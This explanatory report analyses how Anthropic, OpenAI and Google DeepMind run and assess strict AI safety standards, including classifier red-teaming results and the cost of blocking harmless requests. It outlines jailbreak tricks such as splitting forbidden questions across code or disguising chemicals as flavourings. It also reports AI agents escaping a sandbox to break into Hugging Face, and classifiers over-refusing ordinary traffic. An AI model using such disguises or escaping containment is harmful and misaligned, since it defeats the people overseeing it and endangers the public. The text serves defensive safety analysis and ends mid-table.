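# How AI labs learn from running strict safety standards and revise their methods

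## What a high AI safety standard requires and what operating experience means

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on catastrophic risk. In these policies, they name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and commit to stricter protections once a model has such an ability or testers can no longer rule it out. Those protections make up a high safety standard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first put one into force in May 2025 under the name AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). OpenAI and Google DeepMind have drawn up comparable levels.

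A developer can test its protections before release, but it learns how they perform with real customers and attackers only by running them. Nuclear engineers call this kind of knowledge operating experience, and AI companies have begun to gather similar knowledge.

### Why safeguards follow capability

Strict protections include filters, which use costly computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, and security rules, which slow down the engineers who work on a model. Most models lack the abilities that would justify these burdens. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's written policy on catastrophic risk, reserves the strictest safeguards for the models that pose greater risk and places fewer restrictions on the rest.

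Capability thresholds turn that principle into a rule. Anthropic defines a threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model would carry meaningfully more risk under its existing safeguards and so requires the next level of safeguards. Setting it in advance matters because a company that has finished a lucrative model will find it easy to argue that the model is not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

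The threshold behind ASL-3 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic reasoned that this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause harm with these weapons, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

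Nobody can test this directly, so evaluators rely on substitute tasks and expert judgement, and results near the threshold are ambiguous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force when ASL-3 began, therefore requires the company to show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If it cannot, it must treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

Crossing a threshold can require two kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards limit what people can get out of a model through the developer's own service. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering what users send, and monitoring for abuse. Security safeguards protect the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring. Some thresholds require only one kind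 of protection. Under version 2.2, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would have required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case on the risk that the model pursues goals of its own, but not the ASL-3 deployment standard.

### The vocabulary of misuse safeguards

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that discusses detective novels, and the librarians do not want it to give away the endings. They add a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that reads each question and answer and blocks those that reveal the culprit. If it blocks a reader who only asked which chapter the detective first appears in, that is a *false positive*. A *jailbreak* is a trick that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending anyway, such as asking for a condolence card addressed to the murderer's family. If the same wording works for nearly every novel in the catalogue, it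 is a *universal jailbreak*. The librarians might pay a few crime-fiction fans to attack the chatbot and report what they find, which is called *red-teaming*. They could also use *offline monitoring*, in which a slower, more careful program rereads the day's conversations every night to find endings that slipped out and harmless questions that the classifier blocked.

Anthropic's classifiers work the same way. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how staff first sorted possible uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, permissible but related to the weapons threat, and clearly permissible. They then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models on them to block prohibited uses and allow the rest. At launch, these classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also uses offline monitoring, which can be slower and more expensive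 to run and is therefore more accurate, but it happens too late to stop the answer.

Universal jailbreaks get most of the attention mainly because of how biological weapons are made. Experts whom Anthropic consulted described the work as slow, skilled and prone to failure, with steps at which many attempts get stuck. An AI model would add danger mostly by helping over a long period and many exchanges, and one leaked fact does little. Anthropic therefore does not claim that ASL-3 stops every jailbreak or keeps commonly available single facts from coming out. Someone who extracts one forbidden answer from an ASL-3 model has found a flaw, but has not shown that the standard failed to do what Anthropic claims it does.

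### ASL-2 and ASL-3

Until May 2025 Anthropic ran all its models under ASL-2. The deployment standard required Anthropic to publish a description of each significant new model, enforce a usage policy, train models to refuse harmful requests, detect abuse automatically, filter the data customers use to adapt a model, and give users a way to report dangerous output. The security standard required a system that could probably stop most opportunistic thieves.

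ASL-2 is largely a list of things Anthropic has to do. ASL-3 is stricter and also requires the company to show that its measures make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. It has to show this against seven criteria, which range from mapping the threats to covering copies of the model on partners' platforms, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has met them.

The ASL-3 security standard aims for high protection against most attackers who try to steal model weights. Anthropic includes in this group hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that attack broadly without singling the company out. It added more than 100 security controls to protect against them. The standard does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated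 insiders who hold or can request access to the weights. Anthropic leaves out the states and the best-resourced groups because the model should not add meaningfully to the harm they can already do. It has to confirm this by checking that the model does not need the next standard up, ASL-4.

### The levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, the latest published) defines two levels and applies them to areas that include cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set out these levels in April 2025 in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research together with misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

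| Level | What it means | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI: Critical | The model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Safeguards already during development |
| Google DeepMind: Tracked Capability Level | Significant risk, at a lower level of ability than the Critical level | Assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk |
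| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | The minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path, if nobody mitigates the risk | Mitigations, plus a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) |

The timing of OpenAI's safeguards in the table comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google and OpenAI define "critical" differently. Going by those definitions, Google's Critical level is probably closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical.

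The companies also differ in how they decide that a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind allows itself to consider what other public models can do, on the reasoning that its own release adds little risk if equally capable models have few protections. This reasoning about marginal risk is hard to fault, but it also lets a careless competitor lower the standard for every company that uses it. Google DeepMind concedes the underlying problem, since it expects its mitigations to protect society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reports that the company nonetheless raised its own security target for misuse risks in version 3.1, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

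OpenAI worked out at least part of its response to Critical capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, only once a model had come near that level. Soon after version 2 of the framework came out, a commentator objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not worked out how it would respond to such capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring of all use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter isolation rules.

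### Activating ASL-3 early

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, it judged the ASL-2 standard sufficient but noticed that the model had improved somewhat on tasks used as proxies for biological weapons work. To avoid being unprepared, it decided then to have stronger protections ready for its next frontier model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them.

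Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some of these tasks, including ones on acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, and noted that this takes longer to determine the closer a model is to it. It launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 anyway, ruled out the need for ASL-4, and left open a return to ASL-2. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

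Anthropic's stated motive was practice. Its announcement said the early start let it focus on "developing, testing, and refining these protections before we needed them." Anthropic described itself as acting "proactively", but its policy left it less freedom at launch than that word suggests. The policy allowed it to release a model only if it had shown that the model was safely below the threshold or had ASL-3 in place. Because the evaluation was unfinished, ASL-3 was the only option. Anthropic made the real choice earlier, when it decided to build the safeguards ahead of time. Without them, it would probably have had to hold the model back.

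Early activation also has drawbacks. Users had requests blocked because of a danger that nobody had confirmed. And a period without incidents under ASL-3 is hard to interpret, because the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been of little use to attackers anyway.

### Operating experience

Operating experience is what a developer learns by running safeguards in daily use, as opposed to testing them before release. Anthropic expected it to bring up "new and perhaps unexpected issues and opportunities". Red-teamers can show before launch that a filter resists the attacks they thought of, but not how many biology students it will frustrate by blocking legitimate questions.

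In nuclear power, "operating experience" refers to a formal programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that issues safety standards, describes it in a June 2018 guide, *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*. Staff report events at the plant, including minor ones and near misses, and the operator collects reports from other plants and from other industries, such as air transport. The operator screens the reports for importance, investigates the serious events in depth and looks for trends across the minor ones. Managers approve corrective actions, track them and check whether they worked. The operator shares what it has learned and periodically reviews the programme. The IAEA also asks managers for a "just culture", in which nobody is punished for mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful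 violations are not tolerated.

An AI developer also has to collect, screen and analyse operating experience, make corrections and share what it learns, but its experience comes from blocked requests and reported jailbreaks rather than faulty valves. The nuclear model fits less well for sharing, because safeguards against misuse are closer to nuclear security than to plant safety. The IAEA left security out of its guide, mainly because some of that information may have to stay confidential. An account of a new jailbreak helps attackers as well as other developers, which is why Anthropic withheld the details of its weapons scenarios.

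OpenAI went through part of the loop in 2026. In July, its AI agents escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the designers already knew what they were looking for. A new case in September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. Both detection times come from OpenAI itself.

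### Timeline, May 2025 to November 2026

- 14 May 2025: Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect.
- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.
- 22 September 2025: Google DeepMind (2025) announces a new version of its framework with sharper definitions of the Critical Capability Levels.
- 19 February 2026: Anthropic sets itself the goal, now archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme together.
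- 17 April 2026: Google DeepMind adds Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1.
- 28 May 2026: OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate framework for new legal requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in part of its training and plans to revise the Preparedness Framework.
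- August 2026: Anthropic records new thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026).
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI designates Astra its first Critical model, in *Path to Astra*.
- September 2026: OpenAI's monitoring flags a model that reached the live internet during training.
- 6 October 2026: Anthropic completes its internal red-teaming goal, by its own assessment.
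- 18 November 2026: OpenAI describes safety reviews at each stage of development and confirms that it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: The Swedish site Techkoll relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy; Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) is an AI-written, second-hand account.

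## Deciding in advance what evidence would show that safeguards work

If a developer finds three universal jailbreaks in its first year of running a filter, nobody can tell whether the developer did well or badly unless it wrote down beforehand how many it expected and how quickly it meant to fix them.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to compile a Safeguards Report, a document arguing that its measures met the ASL-3 standard, before releasing a model that needed them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the argument succeeded. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the redacted public version of the May 2025 report on misuse safeguards.

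### The seven criteria

The argument has to satisfy seven criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic has to do | What it offered in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways to misuse the model catastrophically, and revise the map over time | A summary, with the details kept internal |
| Defence in depth | Build several layers, so that one catches what another misses | Refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, and ways of learning about jailbreaks that get past both |
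| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Tests of earlier classifiers and of the version about to launch |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it finds and repairs breaches before they add meaningfully to the danger | A response plan and an experiment in retraining classifiers |
| Monitoring | Specify in advance the evidence that would show the risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly | A list of things to watch and a yearly review |
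| Trusted users | Set rules for giving vetted customers a less restricted model, with other controls that protect equally well | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
| Third-party environments | Document how copies on partners' platforms meet the other criteria | Internal documents, published only in outline |

The red-teaming criterion has no pass mark. Anthropic explained in a footnote to the policy that the right mark depends on things such as how well it monitors and how fast it responds to jailbreaks. This is sensible, because a filter that breaks every month may be safe enough if staff repair it within hours but unsafe if repairs take months. But without a pass mark, the company could wait until it had seen the results to decide what counted as passing.

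### From a threat model to a target

Anthropic's experts had described slow, failure-prone projects. Anthropic roughly estimated that an attacker without expertise would need weeks or months, and dozens of answers from the model, for such a project.

A universal jailbreak is really useful to this attacker only if it also keeps the model's answers nearly as detailed and correct as those of an unguarded model. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak a "highly effective universal jailbreak". When Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them, so it focused on those an attacker could find with an internet search and aimed to make them rare and short-lived.

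An attacker could also discover a jailbreak himself, buy one on the black market, exploit a trusted customer's exemption, obtain stolen model weights, or piece together what he needs from innocent-looking questions. Anthropic judged each of these unlikely but gave no numerical estimates. It reasoned that an attacker who wanted a private jailbreak would have to find one well before all the paid red-teamers and hobbyists who were also looking.

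The target depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker needs help for weeks. A novice might instead extract a complete plan in one long session and then work from it for months without the model. Anthropic said it had no confident view of how likely this was. It left such cases out of its main analysis, reasoning that someone working for months would gain far more by coming back for advice. That seems plausible for work in which many attempts fail. But if it is wrong, a jailbreak that works for a single afternoon could be enough, and the number of days on which jailbreaks are available would be a poor measure of the danger.

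When Anthropic first tested its classifiers, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the test questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's threat model partly addresses this objection, because an attacker who gets two answers out of ten is still stuck. However, a partial jailbreak that covered the steps where many attempts fail could be more useful to an attacker than one that covered every other step.

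### Red-teaming the earlier classifiers

Most of the evidence from human attackers concerned earlier versions of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a private test in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a model guarded by a prototype answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. The prototype probably resisted attacks partly because it refused too readily, rejecting too many harmless requests as well. It also cost too much to run.

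In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and showed the participant whether it was detailed enough to pass. Of the participants, 339 got past the first question and four got past all eight. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days.

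According to the safeguards report, each of the four successful participants needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. All 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours, or roughly eleven each. Even after getting seven answers, the successful participants needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

Anthropic counted only one of the four results as a clear universal jailbreak. It judged another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and change the method between questions, and it ruled that the other two did not meet the contest's definition. The distinction matters for research on classifiers, but it matters less to an attacker, who gets all eight answers whether one method produced them or several.

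The contest was easier than a real attack. A real attacker has no grader and can check an answer only by trying it out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally have repaired them. But a real attacker is not limited to a week.

Anthropic also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. It scored successful jailbroken answers by how many details they shared with an unguarded model's answers, and reported that the unguarded model scored "consistently much higher". Its figures show this for seven of the eight questions, but on the other the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, at 4.8 points against 4.4. Across all eight, the jailbroken answers earned about 70 per cent of the unguarded model's points. However, participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so, as Anthropic acknowledged, the scores largely reflect where people stopped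 rather than how much they could have extracted.

A small trial avoided this problem. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied a working jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The people using the model without safeguards did significantly better than everyone else. Those with the jailbreak did no better than those with internet search, even though they had an extra day because of technical problems. This is the most direct evidence that a jailbreak can succeed and still be of little use. But groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

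### Testing the version about to launch

Anthropic ran automated tests on the version of the classifiers it was preparing to launch. It counted an attempt as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the request or the model's answer.

| Test material | Share blocked by the release candidate |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme | 98.3% (earlier system: 93.1%) |
| 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
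| Material from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark on virology | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a benchmark of stand-in questions about weapons-related knowledge | 64.6% |

The last three rows are coverage tests, which check whether the classifiers recognise the full range of dangerous subjects. The low scores on WMDP and the VCT are acceptable because a classifier aimed narrowly at weapons should let many of their questions through. WMDP uses stand-ins for dangerous questions, and the VCT leaves out some clearly hazardous information. A score near 100 per cent on either test would suggest that the classifier was blocking ordinary biology.

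The argument depends mostly on the comparison between 98.3 and 93.1 per cent, because it measures the release candidate against a system that people had attacked for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the new classifiers stop more of the same attacks, they should be at least as hard to break. The share of attacks that got through fell by about three quarters, from 6.9 to 1.7 per cent. But people had designed these attacks against an early version, so the test cannot show what happens once attackers adapt to the new one.

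Anthropic gave reasons why its results might not carry over to the live service. The classifiers it planned to run for customers were smaller than the ones people had attacked and had a lower target for false positives, which generally means letting more doubtful requests through. Some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so a real attacker's questions might be easier than the contest's. The contest was about chemical weapons, whereas the classifiers at launch covered only biological ones. Few models had classifiers of this kind at the time, and Anthropic expected attackers to learn how to deal with them. It expected defenders to learn too, and did not claim to know who would gain more.

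### One day in five to ten

Based on this evidence, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

Over a year, one day in ten comes to about 37 days and one day in five to 73. How many jailbreaks that allows depends on how long each stays open:

share of days exposed = (jailbreaks per year × days each stays open) ÷ 365

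Anthropic thought it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. If jailbreaks don't overlap, the forecast allows for about four to seven a year that each stay open for ten days, or 37 to 73 that each last one day. The days count from when a jailbreak becomes public, even if Anthropic learns of it later. A jailbreak that circulates unnoticed for three weeks and takes another week to fix would use up 28 days, most of the 37 allowed at the low end of the forecast.

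The forecast fits the threat model because an attacker who relied on public jailbreaks during a sixty-day project would, on average, have a working one on six to twelve days. They would also have to learn a new method whenever Anthropic closed the old one. These interruptions would hinder an attacker much less if they could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak worked.

Anthropic based the figure on argument rather than calculation. It argued that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, that it would notice them through its bounty programme and through firms it pays to watch public forums and black markets, and that each repair would make the system harder to break. It also expected few people to try, because the classifiers block a narrow range of subjects and customers with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions. The forecast depends heavily on this last point. The public contest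 produced one clear universal jailbreak in a week, while the forecast allows for only a handful of ten-day jailbreaks in a year. Both can be true only if attackers outside the contest are fewer, worse equipped or less inclined to publish than the contestants were.

The forecast can be checked against the jailbreaks that came to light after launch, but its wording makes it hard to score. A jailbreak is "publicly known" if a simple internet search would turn it up, so one that criminals share privately does not count. It is "highly effective" if the answers lose little of their quality, which Anthropic conceded is often unclear. Anthropic also did not say over what period to take the average. If the classifiers on the model's answers fail and harmful answers get out, Anthropic regards that as similar to a period with a universal jailbreak, though worse.

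Despite these gaps, Anthropic's forecast could be proved wrong in a way that a promise of strong protection could not. The company was loose about what would follow if the forecast failed. It thought that if jailbreaks turned up far more often than expected, it would very likely notice and be able to consider more burdensome remedies.

### The watch list and the 30-day rule

Anthropic listed the assumptions behind its argument and undertook to keep checking them. It would watch:

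- the threat model, including how long an attacker needs access, how many potential attackers there are and how complicated the route to a weapon is;
- whether it can still provide classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response for all its deployed models;
- whether the safeguards perform equally well across its products;
- whether highly effective universal jailbreaks are publicly available;
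- whether login credentials have leaked, particularly from customers exempt from the classifiers;
- whether the classifiers cover all the dangerous subjects, judging by expert advice and patterns of use;
- whether the bounty still attracts enough red-teamers and pays enough compared with what jailbreaks fetch elsewhere.

One check on the bounty programme is to monitor the black-market price of jailbreaks. If a jailbreak sells for more there than Anthropic pays for it, a month with few reports may only mean that the finders are selling elsewhere, so it is weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

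When Anthropic learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take appropriate corrective action within 30 days. This deadline applies to problems with the argument as a whole, and the company is supposed to fix ordinary jailbreaks faster. The officer must also consider the whole list before the company releases a significantly different model, uses an existing model in a new kind of product, or offers access that is harder to police, such as letting customers retrain the model. The company reassesses whether its safeguards are sufficient at least once a year.

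Anthropic gave a number for only one of the seven items, the availability of jailbreaks. For the rest, it did not say how large a change would count as meaningful, so in practice the officer decides when the 30 days begin. It also described its possible responses, such as more powerful classifiers or higher bounties, as examples and not commitments. Under the monitoring criterion, Anthropic is supposed to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, but it mostly specified where it would look without saying what it would have to find.

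### Anthropic's reading of its own standard

The ASL-3 standard requires robustness against persistent misuse but doesn't define how much. Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build and use the weapons the standard covers, and put significant obstacles in that person's way. A stricter interpretation could require protection against every route to such a weapon, or safeguards that never fail. Anthropic wrote the standard, chose the less strict interpretation, and then concluded that its own safeguards were sufficient.

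Anthropic raised this objection itself and replied that a numerical limit on the risk would rest on guesswork, because nobody has solid statistics on how often AI would help someone build such a weapon. It also pointed out that the policy requires the company to monitor for jailbreaks and repair them quickly, which would make little sense if the standard allowed none. Finally, it argued that since the policy calls for measures in proportion to the risk, the company should not have to bear extreme burdens to block unlikely paths.

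The reply about repairs is convincing against anyone who demands perfection. The reply about statistics only partly supports Anthropic's position. It explains why the company cannot put a number on the risk of catastrophe, but not why it could not set a pass mark for its safeguards, such as how many hours a skilled attacker should need to get past them. Anthropic was willing to put a number on how often jailbreaks would be available, which is a similar measure.

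Another weakness is that Anthropic published its reading in the same document as the results, three months after the public contest. Nobody outside the company can therefore confirm that the target for the launch decision came before the evidence. This is less of a problem for the forecast and the watch list, because Anthropic published them before the experience that would test them.

### How OpenAI states that safeguards are sufficient

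As written, OpenAI's framework demands more on this point. For each safeguard, OpenAI commits to choosing a measure of how well it works and an efficacy threshold that it must reach. OpenAI also writes Safeguards Reports, which set out how severe harm could come about, which safeguards address each route, how effective those safeguards are and how much risk remains. To show that safeguards work against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that these users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

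OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or call for stronger measures, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The framework does not say how much risk may remain. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the level of assurance required was very unclear. If evidence emerges that a safeguard is not working as expected, OpenAI promises to verify the evidence and review the safeguards, but it sets no deadline comparable to Anthropic's 30 days.

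In September 2026, OpenAI applied this test to Astra, its first model at the Critical level. It said the safeguards had to stop malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, and had to detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Its evidence included jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that the company had retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and run new rounds of automated red-teaming.

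These results are good evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak than the earlier model. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is hard enough, because neither announcement gives the refusal rate that OpenAI required. Classifiers and offline monitoring back up the model's own refusals, so the remaining 8.5 per cent is not the share of attacks that would succeed in practice. Neither announcement includes a forecast of how often working jailbreaks would be available, so outsiders have no figure to compare with later experience.

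Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI plans to revise the framework. The revision may change the test. In the safety reviews OpenAI described in November, it asks at each stage, from research to internal use to release, whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

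## Measuring wrongly blocked requests and running costs on live traffic

A developer needs live traffic to properly measure how often a filter blocks harmless users, who those users are, and how much computing power the filter needs, because all three depend on what millions of people type.

Artificial test questions are a weak substitute for live traffic. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear weapons questions on hundreds of prompts it had generated from examples from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and blocked no harmless ones. But if the test contained, say, 300 harmless prompts, a filter that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests would still have about a 5 per cent chance of blocking none of them. Across 10 million harmless requests, that filter would block about 100,000.

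### Why nearly all blocks are wrong

Dangerous requests are so rare that most of what even an accurate filter blocks is harmless. Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10 million requests, 10 of them harmful. If the filter catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of the rest, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests along with the nine harmful ones.

share of blocks that are right = harmful requests caught ÷ (harmful requests caught + harmless requests blocked)

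| | Filter wrongly blocks 0.05% | Filter wrongly blocks 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, out of 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
| Blocks that are right | about 1 in 560 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Catching the tenth harmful request would raise the share of correct blocks in the middle column only to about one in 500.

A single block is therefore very weak evidence that a user means harm. A developer that closed an account after every block would shut out hundreds of harmless customers for each dangerous one, and staff who read every blocked request would go through 5,000 to find nine dangerous ones. Repeated blocks on one account are stronger evidence, since attackers usually have to try many times, but a virologist's ordinary work could produce the same pattern.

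When almost all traffic is harmless, the share of all requests that a filter blocks nearly equals its false-positive rate, so a developer can estimate that rate without checking by hand which blocked requests were harmless.

### Cutting refusals in the first classifiers

By Anthropic's count, the prototype classifiers that withstood two months of paid attacks refused about 44 per cent of traffic from Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

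For the improved version, Anthropic greatly expanded the list of harmless topics in the classifiers' constitution, the written rules from which it generates training examples. It also built the classifiers from a smaller model and reset their cut-offs, the scores above which they block an exchange. Anthropic looked for the cut-offs that stopped the most jailbreaks while raising the rate of wrong blocks by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It allowed up to 5 per cent wrong blocks on single questions.

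On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a rise Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. However, they covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic used the same method with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74 per cent, more than four times as high.

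The need to avoid delay also limited the design. Users expect an answer to start appearing almost at once, so the classifier on answers scores each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high. A filter that waited for the complete answer would have more information, but users would see nothing until the answer was finished.

### Redesigning the classifiers

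In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it might add classifiers that run on a model's internals if jailbreaks became too common or too hard to fix. *Constitutional Classifiers++* described such a system in January 2026. The redesign had to deal with new attacks as well as running costs.

The earlier design used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and attackers exploited this separation. They could scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and have the model reassemble it, so that the request looked like code. They could also tell the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked like cookery. Such tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, dropped from 74 per cent to 32 under one attack and to 49 under another. The difference worried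 Anthropic because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced the model's capability less.

To close the gap, Anthropic replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the question and answer together while the model is still writing. It needed no special training because the existing request classifier worked well on the whole exchange. But a larger model now had to read every answer, which raised the computing cost of the safeguards by 50%.

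Anthropic then put a cheaper classifier, about a third the size, in front of the large one. The smaller one screens every exchange and passes on about one in ten. It never refuses anything, so it can raise many false alarms without users noticing. Together with a newer model and more efficient software, this cut the running cost by a factor of 5.4. Much of the saving came from the newer model and software, which alone cut the large classifier's cost to a third. The smaller classifier accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining cost because it had to read every exchange.

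A linear probe avoids most of that computation. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers for every token, called activations, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to score how harmful the exchange is likely to be. Anthropic estimated that for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

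Training the probe was harder than running it. Each training example carries one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer can open with the same harmless sentences as an innocent one, and ordinary training would push the probe to rate those sentences as 50 per cent likely to be harmful. Anthropic instead gave each token a weight in training:

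weight of token t = exp(z_t) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all scored tokens in the exchange

Here z_t is the probe's raw score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd word from triggering an alarm. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless even when the exchange later becomes harmful. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. This weighting suits a filter that ends the answer at the first alarm.

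On recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as the large classifier. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe did flag more harmless science questions, however. In the final design, the probe screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

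Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real requests without affecting what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would increase the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4 traffic by about 1 per cent.

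The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguards (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
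| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
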